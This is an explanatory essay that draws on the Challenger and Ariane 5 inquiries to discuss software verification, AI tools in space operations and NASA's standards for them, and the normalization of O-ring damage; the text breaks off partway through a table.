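# Lessons of the Challenger and Ariane 5 losses for software and AI tools in space operations

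## The two losses and how spacecraft software is checked

NASA lost the reusable Space Shuttle orbiter Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its partners lost the first Ariane 5, a rocket for launching satellites, on 4 June 1996. Official inquiries traced the loss of Challenger to a rubber seal and the loss of Ariane 5 to a piece of software, and both criticised how people had judged the vehicles ready to fly. Engineers have since drawn general ideas about safety from the two cases. These ideas are now relevant to AI tools that help people plan space missions, prepare commands, monitor spacecraft and check their software.

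### Challenger

Challenger lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. on mission 51-L. The crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, who was to give lessons from orbit. The main cargo was a NASA communications satellite and a smaller satellite for observing Halley's Comet. The air near the pad was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier Shuttle launch.

A Space Shuttle launched using the orbiter's engines, which burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen from a large External Tank, and two solid-fuel boosters on either side of the tank. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. About two-thirds of a second into Challenger's flight, cameras recorded smoke spurting from a joint near the bottom of the right booster. A flame appeared there at 59 seconds and struck the External Tank, which began to leak hydrogen about six seconds later. At 73 seconds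 the tank failed, its contents burned almost explosively, and aerodynamic forces broke the orbiter apart at 46,000 feet (14 km). All seven crew members died.

President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission of people with no connection to the mission, chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission delivered its *Report to the President*, which NASA also publishes as the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, on 6 June 1986. The commission concluded that Challenger was lost because the seal failed in that joint near the bottom of the right booster. It blamed the failure on "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", including temperature. It also found that the decision to launch contributed to the accident. The managers who made that decision did not know that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker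 of the boosters, still opposed launching in such cold.

### Ariane 5

Flight 501, the maiden flight of Ariane 5, left Kourou in French Guiana on the morning of 4 June 1996. The rocket flew normally for about 30 seconds after lift-off. Then its two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's motion and attitude, stopped within about a twentieth of a second of each other because a number in their software had grown too large for its storage. The main computer read diagnostic data from a stopped unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered and broke up about 32 seconds after lift-off (39 seconds after main engine ignition). It then destroyed itself, as designed, at an altitude of about 4 km. Nobody was aboard. The wreckage of the rocket and its payload fell on mangrove swamp and savanna near the pad.

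ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that the heads of ESA and the French space agency CNES immediately set up an independent inquiry board. The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions chaired it. In the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Lions and eight colleagues found that the rocket had lost all guidance and attitude information because of "specification and design errors" in the software of its inertial units. The evidence is unusually good because searchers recovered both units from the wreckage, investigators read out their memories, and a simulation using the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

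### What worked and what failed

Ariane 5 was lost because its software failed while its hardware worked, but Challenger was lost because a booster seal failed. The Rogers Commission reviewed Challenger's guidance, navigation and control data and found that the sensors and software had apparently performed as designed until the signal stopped. The control system countered the wind during ascent and, from about 62 seconds into the flight, the sideways push from the leaking booster as well. When the hydrogen supply failed and the main engines overheated, their controllers began to shut them down automatically, as they should have.

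Ariane 5's ignition and lift-off were normal, and its engines performed within specification. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board noted a pressure variation in the hydraulics of the main engine nozzle from 22 seconds onward but judged it unrelated to the loss. The nozzles moved as the computer commanded. The board described the two inertial units as still healthy when their own software switched them off.

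Challenger was lost to a hardware failure and Ariane 5 to a software failure, but both failures came from faulty design. On Challenger, the fault was in the design of a booster joint made of steel, putty and rubber. The Rogers Commission found that no flight hardware shipped to the launch site fell outside the Shuttle's design specifications.

### The inquiry documents

Most of what is known about the two accidents comes from three documents. The Rogers Commission's main volume covers the physical cause, the launch decision, the history of the joint and the state of NASA's safety organisation. Further volumes contain technical appendices and the hearings. The Commission relied on supporting teams from NASA, whose members had taken no part in launching the mission. It did not try to investigate every part of the Shuttle in detail.

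*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, partly filled that gap. It appears as Appendix F in the commission's second volume. Feynman wanted to know whether the weaknesses behind the accident existed outside the booster programme, so he looked at the main engines and the avionics (the computers with their sensors and actuators). He found a similar slackening of standards in the engine programme but praised the checking of the flight software. Appendix F is shorter and blunter than the main report, and it gives one member's judgement rather than a finding of the commission.

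The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board worked for about five weeks, from 13 June to 19 July 1996. Its report is brief, and the finer technical detail is in a separate report with restricted circulation. The board drew on documents and presentations from the project teams, and by its own account did not evaluate the telemetry itself or review the whole launcher. Its conclusions are therefore strongest on the inertial units and the testing around them, and they leave out much of how the programme's partners worked together.

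### From requirements to a launch

A space project starts with written requirements and, if all goes well, ends with people signing that the vehicle meets them. NASA divides the work into phases with "key decision points" between them. At each point, an official called the decision authority decides whether the project is ready to continue. A project that is not ready may fix its deficiencies and try again, or NASA may end it.

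In the early phases, engineers decide what the mission must do and divide the functions among hardware, software and people. They then break the top-level requirements down into specifications for each subsystem. These can be very concrete. The specification for Ariane 5's inertial unit required it to respond to any exception (an error that a computer detects while running a program) by reporting the failure to the rest of the rocket, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

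A preliminary design review closes this stage. NASA (2023) requires a project to settle its verification and validation plans by then; the previous edition of the rules called for the results of that work but set no date for the plans. A critical design review follows and should come before anyone starts coding the software that the project will deliver. After coding, engineers assemble and test the software, from single components up to end-to-end tests that include the spacecraft, the ground system and the data processing. Programming often continues after launch. For example, NASA notes that engineers may write and transmit a planetary probe's software while the probe is on its way.

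Ariane 5's control system went through a similar series of tests, starting with each piece of equipment, then the software of the main computer, then each assembled stage and finally the complete system. Each level of testing was meant to check whatever the level below could not. All the major partners and some outside experts took part in reviews alongside the tests, and the partners made important design decisions jointly, at several levels of contract.

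The last formal check is the flight readiness review. The Rogers Commission described the Shuttle's review as a chain of certifications up through four levels of management, starting with the contractors.

| Level | What happened at this level | Challenger's last flight |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready | Joseph Kilminster signed for Morton Thiokol's boosters on 9 January 1986 |
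| III | NASA project managers at the Johnson and Marshall centres took the contractors' certificates; Kennedy's director chaired a review of launch support | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, signed an endorsement with Kilminster on 15 January |
| II | Each part of the programme endorsed its readiness to the Shuttle program manager at Johnson | Arnold Aldrich held the post |
| I | The associate administrator for space flight chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch | Jesse Moore's review took place on 15 January; on 23 January he declared the mission ready, subject to some remaining work |

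A Mission Management Team became responsible for readiness 48 hours before launch and held a formal meeting one day before the scheduled launch. Senior officials encouraged people to report any new problem in the meantime. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had followed the steps of this procedure for Challenger. But nobody raised the booster joints at the review on 15 January, even though earlier flights had returned with damaged seals.

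### The basic terms

In the glossary of its software rules, NASA defines verification as confirmation that a product properly reflects its requirements, or that "you built it right". Ariane 5's inertial unit was required to shut down its processor after an exception, so a test that provoked an exception and confirmed the shutdown would have been verification. On flight 501, both units shut down as required.

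Validation is confirmation that the product fulfils its intended use, or that "you built the right thing". In 1977 NASA carried a test orbiter, the Enterprise, into the air on top of a modified Boeing 747 and released it five times to glide to a landing. According to the Rogers Commission, these flights validated the orbiter's computers and other systems, because they showed the equipment doing its job in actual flight. The same NASA glossary also defines validation as checking a system against its specified requirements, which is close to what most engineers mean by verification. It is useful to distinguish the two terms because a product can satisfy every written requirement and still be wrong for the mission.

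Both activities belong to assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system is safe and correct enough to use.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. The ice that built up overnight on Challenger's launch pad was a hazard, even though the commission later found that the pad played no part in the accident. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, was concerned that the ice would make a launch unsafe, and the program manager delayed the countdown so that some of it could melt.

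Redundancy means providing more units than the job needs, so that the failure of one does not end the mission. The Shuttle's main computers are the standard example. As Feynman described them, four identical computers ran the same program on the same sensor readings and compared results from time to time. If one computer's result differed or came late, the other three cut it out of the system. If another failed, the crew would abandon the mission and return using the remaining two. A fifth, independent computer held only the programs for ascent and descent, and could control the descent if more than two of the main four failed. Ariane 5 likewise carried two inertial units and two main computers. NASA labeled a part "Criticality 1" if it had no such backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. The booster O-rings had carried that label since December 1982.

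NASA defines mission-critical software as software that can cause, contribute to or mitigate the loss of capabilities essential to a mission's primary objectives. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered software critical if its failure would put the mission at risk. The software in Ariane 5's inertial units met both definitions because the main computer used their data to steer the rocket.

### Flight software and ground software

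Flight software runs on a rocket or spacecraft and controls it. Ground software runs on Earth, where people use it to design trajectories, train crews, prepare commands and read the data that comes back. The same planning produces both. The Rogers Commission noted that, for Challenger's last mission, the process that turned broad objectives into a detailed flight plan also produced software for the orbiter, the Mission Control Center and the crew's training simulator.

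An error in flight software is dangerous mainly because it can do damage faster than people can react. Ariane 5 broke up little more than two seconds after its first inertial unit shut down. The Shuttle's computers, with about 250,000 lines of code, controlled the whole climb to orbit automatically, so a serious error could also have done its damage before a pilot or controller understood it.

Ground software affects a spacecraft indirectly, through the commands and data that people send up and the decisions they make using its displays. On the third day of Challenger's mission, the crew was to program the comet-watching satellite with data from the Johnson centre in Houston and then release it. A wrong value in that data would have gone into the satellite even if the onboard software had been perfect. There is often more time to catch such a mistake, because someone can inspect a command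 before sending it. But once the spacecraft has carried out the command, it may not matter that the error began on the ground.

NASA sorts software into five classes, from A for human spaceflight to E for early concepts and general research, and a program's class affects how strictly the rules apply to it. Class A includes both the flight and ground systems that a crewed mission needs to carry out its primary task. Software for uncrewed spacecraft falls in Class B, and mission support software in Class C. NASA's chief engineer makes the final decision in disputes over a program's class.

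## What AI tools do in space operations and how they differ from ordinary software

The software on Ariane 5 and the Shuttle followed rules that programmers had written. Most of what people now call AI is learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Space operators have recently begun to try language models, which produce text, code or commands and sometimes read images. According to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a page that NASA updated in November, the agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications after an executive order of 29 September 2026.

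The risk from an AI tool depends largely on its authority, meaning what its output can cause before a person checks it. Some tools only answer operators' questions, while others draft plans or commands for people to approve. Others write or check software, and a few act on board a spacecraft without waiting for instructions from Earth.

### Answering operators' questions

Space operators have to find facts in very long documents. The report of an early mission design study, for example, is typically 200–300 pages long. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, May 2026) tested how well language models could help with this work. No mission depended on the answers.

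In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages before a language model answers a question. The software cuts documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into an embedding and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it. The language model then writes an answer using the question and those passages.

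Belo and colleagues tested the search and the answering separately. For the search, they used documents on limiting space debris to compare eight embedding models with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They had no human-made answer key, so they took the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest for each question and used three other models, called rerankers, to pick out the relevant ones. BM25 and an embedding model called Qwen2-1.5B Instruct performed most consistently. But the test favoured BM25, because a relevant passage outside its top 100 could not enter the answer key.

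Reordering the search results with a reranker also helped. With passages of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), the share of the top three passages that a larger language model rated highly relevant rose from 43% to 48%, and the share it rated completely irrelevant fell from 1.5% to 0.7%.

The researchers tested the answers using 60 questions about ESA missions. For each question, ESA had supplied a correct answer and a passage containing it. The language model was Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The study focused on open models because much mission data is too sensitive for a cloud service, and operators can run open models on a closed network.

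For each question, the model received the right passage along with four irrelevant ones. It answered 56 of the 60 questions correctly, compared with only 3 when it had no passages. Two larger models graded the answers out of 5, giving 3.92 for faithfulness to the passages, 4.02 for relevance to the question and 4.52 for ignoring the irrelevant material.

Three of the four errors involved passages that did not name the mission. When the researchers asked for the size of the solar array on ATHENA, a planned ESA mission, the model had a passage giving an area of 30 square metres. But the passage did not mention ATHENA, so the model replied that the answer was not there. It made similar errors about ATHENA's launch date and the goals of the MarsFAST mission. In the fourth error, the model was asked which organisations had supported a study, but it named those that had requested and funded it.

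An operator who gets no answer can look it up in the document, but one who gets a plausible wrong name may not notice the error. Belo and colleagues suggest attaching the mission's name to each passage, which might prevent most of the failures to answer but would not obviously have prevented the wrong name.

The score of 56 out of 60 probably overstates how well a complete system would do, because the model always had the right passage, and in real use the search would sometimes miss it. The sample is also small, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 97%. But Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a newer one might make fewer of these mistakes.

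### Drafting plans and commands

In an article about its software engineering handbook, the online guide to its software rules, NASA (2026) suggests that AI could propose which rules apply to a project, outline a plan for independent checking, or prepare a checklist for a milestone review. Qualified engineers and assurance staff would have to review and approve each draft.

NASA already uses AI to draft parts of the handbook, and it updated the guidance on software requirements and test plans with AI assistance. According to a NASA log, staff added "AI raw content" to a series of handbook pages on 24 September 2025. The log has a separate column for when they reformatted or reviewed it. This output is guidance for engineers rather than commands for a spacecraft, but NASA has also tried AI planning for a Mars rover, which in December 2025 drove routes that AI had drawn up and engineers had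 checked.

A person who approves a draft may not notice what is missing from it. The reviews before Challenger's last flight show how serious an omission can be. Officials followed the procedure, but nobody raised the booster joints. An AI-drafted checklist might include an item that a tired engineer would forget, but a long and tidy list might also discourage people from asking what else belongs on it.

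### Writing and checking software

Some researchers use language models to develop software for controlling spacecraft. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) used one to improve controllers that bring one spacecraft to another. In the harder of two problems, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked offline on the program that trained the controller and never flew the spacecraft itself.

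On each turn, the model read a description of the problem and the results so far. It then proposed new settings for the training program and wrote down in advance what result would count as a failure. It could change only values in a marked part of the program, so it could not alter the simulated physics or the scoring. A separate program ran the experiment and recorded the result.

After the search, the researchers measured how much the results varied by chance, retrained the best version with new random starting values, and undid the language model's changes one at a time to see which mattered. The controllers for both problems improved by far more than chance could explain. In the docking problem, a random search over the same settings found no workable controller, while the language model's controller stayed out of the forbidden zone in every run.

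The study used a simulation. Its checks guard against a lucky result, but they would not reveal if the simulation had left out something important about a real docking. The model's work was also easier to check than ordinary programming, because the model could adjust only a fixed list of settings.

AI can also check people's work for mistakes. NASA has an AI-assisted hazard review. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's handbook, recommends automated tools for finding defects, security problems and gaps in testing. Assurance staff must still validate the results.

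A tool that writes flight software can have more authority than it appears to, because its code runs without further approval once it is on board. People may review the code for months before then, but any mistakes they miss will still be in it.

### Acting on board

The main reason to let a spacecraft act alone is that contact with Earth is slow or intermittent. Communication delays in deep space range from minutes to hours, according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Satellite Intelligence* that a satellite in low Earth orbit, though much closer, can reach a given ground station only a few times a day, for up to about ten minutes at a time.

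The AI routinely used on board spacecraft performs narrow tasks. One Mars rover chooses its own laser targets with 93% accuracy, according to *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026). Brown argues that such tools solve a bandwidth problem and do not amount to machine judgement. A poor choice wastes a measurement but does not endanger the rover.

Language models have now run in orbit too, though mostly as trials. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, describe three cases:

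- **International Space Station:** An experiment called ASTREA ran a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.54 billion parameters on a computer mounted outside the station. Responses took from about 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes.
- **China's space station:** An AI assistant arrived in July 2025. It combines models on the ground with models on board.
- **A satellite with an NVIDIA H100 processor:** This satellite ran Google's Gemma model on a chip of the kind that data centres use.

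These cases show that language models can run in space, but not that they make good operational decisions there. ASTREA's response times would allow it to advise a crew or plan a slow task, but not to steer a spacecraft. NASA and Google have also tested a proof-of-concept medical robot meant for future missions to the Moon and Mars (Dille, 2026, *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*).

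Hardware is a large part of the difficulty. ASTREA's model stored each parameter in four bits, so its parameters alone would fill about 0.8 gigabytes, three times the working memory of the main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover. Lin and colleagues estimate that a small satellite can give its computing payload only 10–50 watts and spends about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. Operators cannot replace the processor after launch.

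Deng and colleagues propose that an onboard language model interpret an operator's request and choose among skills that engineers have already verified. Other software would check its choices, and conventional controllers, not the model, would directly control the robot's movements. The researchers point to OPS-SAT, a satellite for software experiments that operated until 2024. Its basic systems monitored the experimental computer and could take back control at any time.

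### How learned software differs from coded software

Engineers could state exactly what Ariane 5's inertial unit should do after an exception and find the code that did it. Learned software is harder to check because it usually has neither a complete specification nor code that corresponds to each requirement.

Engineers often use learned software because they cannot write a complete specification. NASA recommends it only where programmers cannot write fixed rules or where the problem is statistical by nature. For example, nobody can list every feature that makes a rock worth studying, so engineers collect examples and train the software to find a pattern in them. The examples then largely take the place of a specification. If they leave out a type of rock or a lighting condition, engineers cannot find the gap by checking the written requirements.

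Conditions can also change after training. NASA distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. An ageing camera that produces darker pictures would cause data drift. Concept drift would occur if engineers replaced a heater and a temperature that had been normal became a sign of a fault.

Requirements are hard to trace in learned software, and testing shows this most clearly. NASA requires tests of safety-critical code to show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the crew has given permission, testers must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the valve opens. A neural network, the most common form of learned software, consists mainly of multiplications and additions. A single input may run almost all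 of its code, so full test coverage would reveal very little about how it behaves on other inputs. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters acting together, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones meet a particular requirement.

An AI tool can also give different answers to the same question. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the "dynamic and probabilistic nature" of AI with conventional deterministic software. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and many systems then choose among the tokens partly at random. A fixed network that makes no random choices, however, should give the same output for the same input, although a small change in the input may still have a surprising effect. Training also introduces variation, which is why Jain and Linares trained their controllers several times.

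Many organisations also use models owned by a supplier. If the supplier replaces the model, a tool may behave differently even though the operator has changed nothing. NASA advises projects to keep versions separate, test a new version before adopting it and have a way to return to the old one. A model stored on a spacecraft avoids unannounced updates, but preparing it for flight can also change its behaviour.

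Deng and colleagues examined this last problem. Engineers shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and the smaller version does not behave exactly like the one they checked on the ground. Deng and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities agree. If the average divergence is *K*, it is possible to sample from the two versions together so that they choose different tokens at most √(*K*/2) of the time on average. For a *K* of 0.02, that is 10%. The limit applies to the text used for the comparison, not to text that the smaller model writes.

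This approach puts fidelity ahead of performance. Deng and colleagues would treat a larger divergence as an unvalidated change, even if compression made the model more accurate. They did not set an acceptable value of *K*, and they tested general-purpose tasks on a computer on the ground, so a mission would still need its own validation.

Coded software can also be unsafe, even when it follows its specification, as Ariane 5's inertial units did when they shut down. However, it gives investigators something definite to examine. After the Ariane 5 accident, they could identify the number that had grown too large and the instruction that had failed to store it.

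### What the standards ask

NASA's mandatory software rules, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and expire in March 2027. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, sets the criteria for deciding whether software is safety-critical and covers assurance and independent checking. NASA's handbook currently uses revision B of that standard.

According to NASA, AI must meet all the requirements of NPR 7150.2. Some of them suit learned software well because they concern what the software is allowed to do, so engineers can apply them to a system without understanding every parameter of a model inside it. For example, NASA requires software in safety-critical and mission-critical systems to check its inputs and outputs and to reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. NASA also requires that no single software action be able to set off a known hazard.

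Other requirements assume that people can read and trace the program. The handbook's AI topic suggests ways to adapt them:

| Requirement in NPR 7150.2D | Difficulty with learned software | NASA's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requirements to design, code and tests (Classes A to C) | No particular line of code produces a given behaviour | Keep records and versions of the data, model, prompts and settings |
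| Test every condition in safety-critical code | A network has few explicit conditions | Show that each part of the network affects the output, and validate it with data from outside the training and test sets |
| Define criteria for accepting the software | A model may be right only some of the time | Set acceptance thresholds in terms of probability, and have people judge ambiguous cases |
| Check off-the-shelf software as thoroughly as similar custom software | The supplier may change or withdraw the model | Check where the model came from, and plan how to replace it |

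NPR 7150.2D also has rules for code that a tool generates automatically. A project must validate the tool, set limits on the use of its code and check that code to the same standard as handwritten code. NASA links its AI guidance to these rules. The rules fit language models imperfectly because a model can answer the same request differently each time, which makes validating it less meaningful. Checking the code itself is therefore more dependable.

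NASA's handbook recommends limiting AI to applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved risk controls and an assurance case, which NASA calls an AI Safety Case. This is a written argument covering the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. A project manager could reasonably find the guidance confusing, because the handbook states that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles but allows such uses if a project can explain why it needs AI and how it will develop, train and test the system.

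The main weakness of this advice on AI is that it is not binding. The chapter of NPR 7150.2D on managing software has no requirements specific to learned software. Safety Critical Labs' *AI Requirements Framework* (2026), whose creator is affiliated with NASA, lists nine areas as missing from existing software standards, including test coverage for machine learning, invented answers, and inputs unlike the training data. The list is a proposal, not NASA policy, but it includes many of the subjects that the handbook covers only as advice.

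NASA is preparing a successor, NPR 7150.2E. The agency had started building the matching version of the handbook by September 2025 and still described the new edition as a future plan in May 2026.

The European standards organisation ECSS (2024) published a handbook on machine learning in space in November 2024. It covers how to interpret a model's outputs and how well a model works when its inputs vary, including when a neural network controls a moving system. It also classifies the ways machine learning can fail and describes a "safety cage", a run-time monitor that keeps a system away from dangerous states. The handbook does not yet cover large language models, as Deng and colleagues noted in October 2026, but ECSS anticipates updates for generative AI. For now, it is therefore more useful for a network that detects clouds than for an assistant that drafts commands.

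### How much to leave to the machine

The number of satellites is one of the strongest arguments for more autonomy. In an August op-ed, *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage. Halliwell expects AI to be able to help soon and asks whether the industry will let it. The case has since become stronger. In November, *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reported the approval of Starmind, a SpaceX system that calls for another million satellites. If each satellite needed one minute of a person's attention a day, the work would fill about 2,000 eight-hour shifts daily.

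Some companies want to do more than ease the workload. The Space Report's *Artificial intelligence shows vast potential for tackling old space problems* quotes Chiara Manfletti, chief executive of the space traffic firm Neuraspace, telling a conference that "we want to take the human out of the loop". According to the same article, computers were still working on niche problems with clearly defined answers.

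The main argument for keeping people in charge is that AI handles unfamiliar situations poorly. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, argues that AI is excellent at processing large amounts of data but struggles with unprecedented events, which are common in space. Since a mistake can destroy a spacecraft or kill people, Camp would leave the heavy computation to AI and the final decisions to human experts. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, similarly concludes that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of space travel and keep people safe. Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, wrote that every active space mission relied on human control as of March 2025.

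The argument about intelligence may soon be outdated because models are improving fast. It applies more strongly to the small models that fit on most spacecraft than to the best models on the ground. The lack of an accepted way to certify AI is a more lasting reason for caution. A model might handle most emergencies better than a person, but an operator would still need evidence of that before relying on it.

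Human control has never required people to approve every action. Events on Ariane 5 and the Shuttle moved too fast for that, so people made their decisions earlier, when they specified, tested and approved the software. With learned software, engineers have to work out which decisions can wait for a person and whether they have enough evidence to leave the others to the software.

NASA describes three forms of oversight. A person can approve each action, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone. The choice depends on the risk and the time available. For a large constellation, operators might supervise routine adjustments but require a person to approve each command that could permanently disable a satellite.

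Approval is useful only if people examine what they approve. NASA warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and recommends measuring how often people override the AI. If operators never reject a command, that could mean the AI is very good or that they have stopped checking. A project could find out which by putting deliberately faulty commands into a simulation and counting how many the operators catch.

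## Normalization of deviance: how damaged seals came to be accepted

"Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people gradually come to accept departures from a design's predictions as normal. She developed it from the history of the Shuttle's booster joints. For more than four years, NASA and Morton Thiokol found O-ring damage that neither had expected, and they kept flying. The fullest account of their reasons, several of which looked sound at the time, is *An Accident Rooted in History*, the sixth chapter of the Rogers Commission's report.

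### How the joint was meant to seal

Workers assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between segments field joints. A rim called the tang on one segment slid into a U-shaped channel called the clevis on the next. Two O-rings sat in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel.

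At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty outward and compress the air in front of it. The compressed air would then force the primary ring into the gap between tang and clevis, sealing it. If the primary ring leaked, the pressure would seat the secondary ring in the same way. Hot gas was not supposed to touch either ring.

Thiokol based the design on the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. A Titan joint had only one O-ring, but its insulation fitted so tightly that the ring did not have to withstand the main pressure. The Shuttle's rings had to withstand that pressure with only putty in front of them. Thiokol had also lengthened the tang to make room for a second, backup ring, which made the tang bend more easily. Adding the backup ring therefore made the joint less like the Titan joint, whose record Thiokol was relying on.

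In 1977, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), an effect called joint rotation. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would bend towards each other and squeeze the rings harder. Thiokol did not believe the rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of the gap.

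Engineers at NASA's Marshall center disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979 Ray drafted a memo, signed by branch chief John Miller, warning that the secondary ring could lose contact with the tang completely. Ray then visited two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought the joint required the ring to do more than it was designed to do. Thiokol apparently never received the memos. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint, but the booster programme replied that existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted the motor as ready.

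### From the first erosion to the last waiver

The first seal erosion occurred on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded the primary ring of the right booster's aft field joint, the same joint that later failed on Challenger, to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight, so nobody had to argue that it was acceptable.

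NASA then rated the joint "Criticality 1R", where the R meant that the part had a backup. But according to the entry itself, the secondary ring might not seal once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup, and in December 1982 they removed the R. Shuttle rules required a backup for such a part, so the joint needed a waiver, which L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, approved on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight.

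The argument for the waiver was that the primary ring was good enough alone, given Titan's record and Thiokol's tests. But some officials did not think they were giving up the backup. Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time, told the commission he had assumed that both rings would work except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts mentioned this exception. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still gave the rating as 1R long afterwards.

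In February 1984, mission 41-B returned with erosion in one field joint and in one nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the motor case. This time Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Erosion, which nobody had designed for, now had an official limit, and the headquarters review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

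A safety check was probably causing much of the damage. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi). The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the ring. Field joints were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. Both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that each ring could seal.

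On mission 51-C in January 1985, the coldest launch up to then, gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the same could happen on the next flight and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's managers cut an 18-page briefing on the problem to a single chart before presenting it at headquarters. The chart's reasons for flying were that the gas acted only briefly and that there was a second ring, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring two years earlier.

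The worst damage occurred in April 1985, in a nozzle joint on mission 51-B. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June, its engineers found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches (4.3 mm) and had never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which meant the Shuttle should not fly until engineers had solved the problem or had enough reason to believe it would not recur.

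Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Marshall said that the nozzle's leak test, at only 100 psi, had let the putty hide a ring that could not seal, and that a test at 200 psi would catch such a ring. This may have been right about the nozzle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why Mulloy had not also put a constraint on the field joints, since the nozzle had just shown that the erosion analysis could be wrong. Mulloy answered that until then the primary rings had always sealed despite some erosion.

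In August, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known case. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and recommended faster work on a solution, but still concluded that flying was safe if each joint was clean, fitted properly and passed the leak test. Thiokol set up a task force, which had 43 ideas for a new field joint by the end of the month but received little support. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened his 1 October report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work.

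In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol proposed closing the seal problem, although the redesign was unfinished. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but because of it, the readiness review for that flight did not list the constraint as open.

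### The "safety factor of three"

Before Challenger's last flight, officials defended the joint by citing a safety factor of three. Erosion on flight 51-C had reached a third of the sealing ring's radius, and in an experiment the ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius.

Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor", which is the load at which a structure fails divided by the load it is designed to carry. A bridge with a safety factor of three should carry its expected traffic without any damage, and the rest of its strength is there for heavier loads or flaws in the steel. If ordinary traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has already failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The booster's designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant that they had misunderstood the joint.

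The size of the margin also depended on which numbers an official chose:

| Erosion compared with the test | Erosion (inches) | Rubber removed in a test where the ring still sealed (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest found in a field joint | 0.053 | 0.125 | 2.4 |
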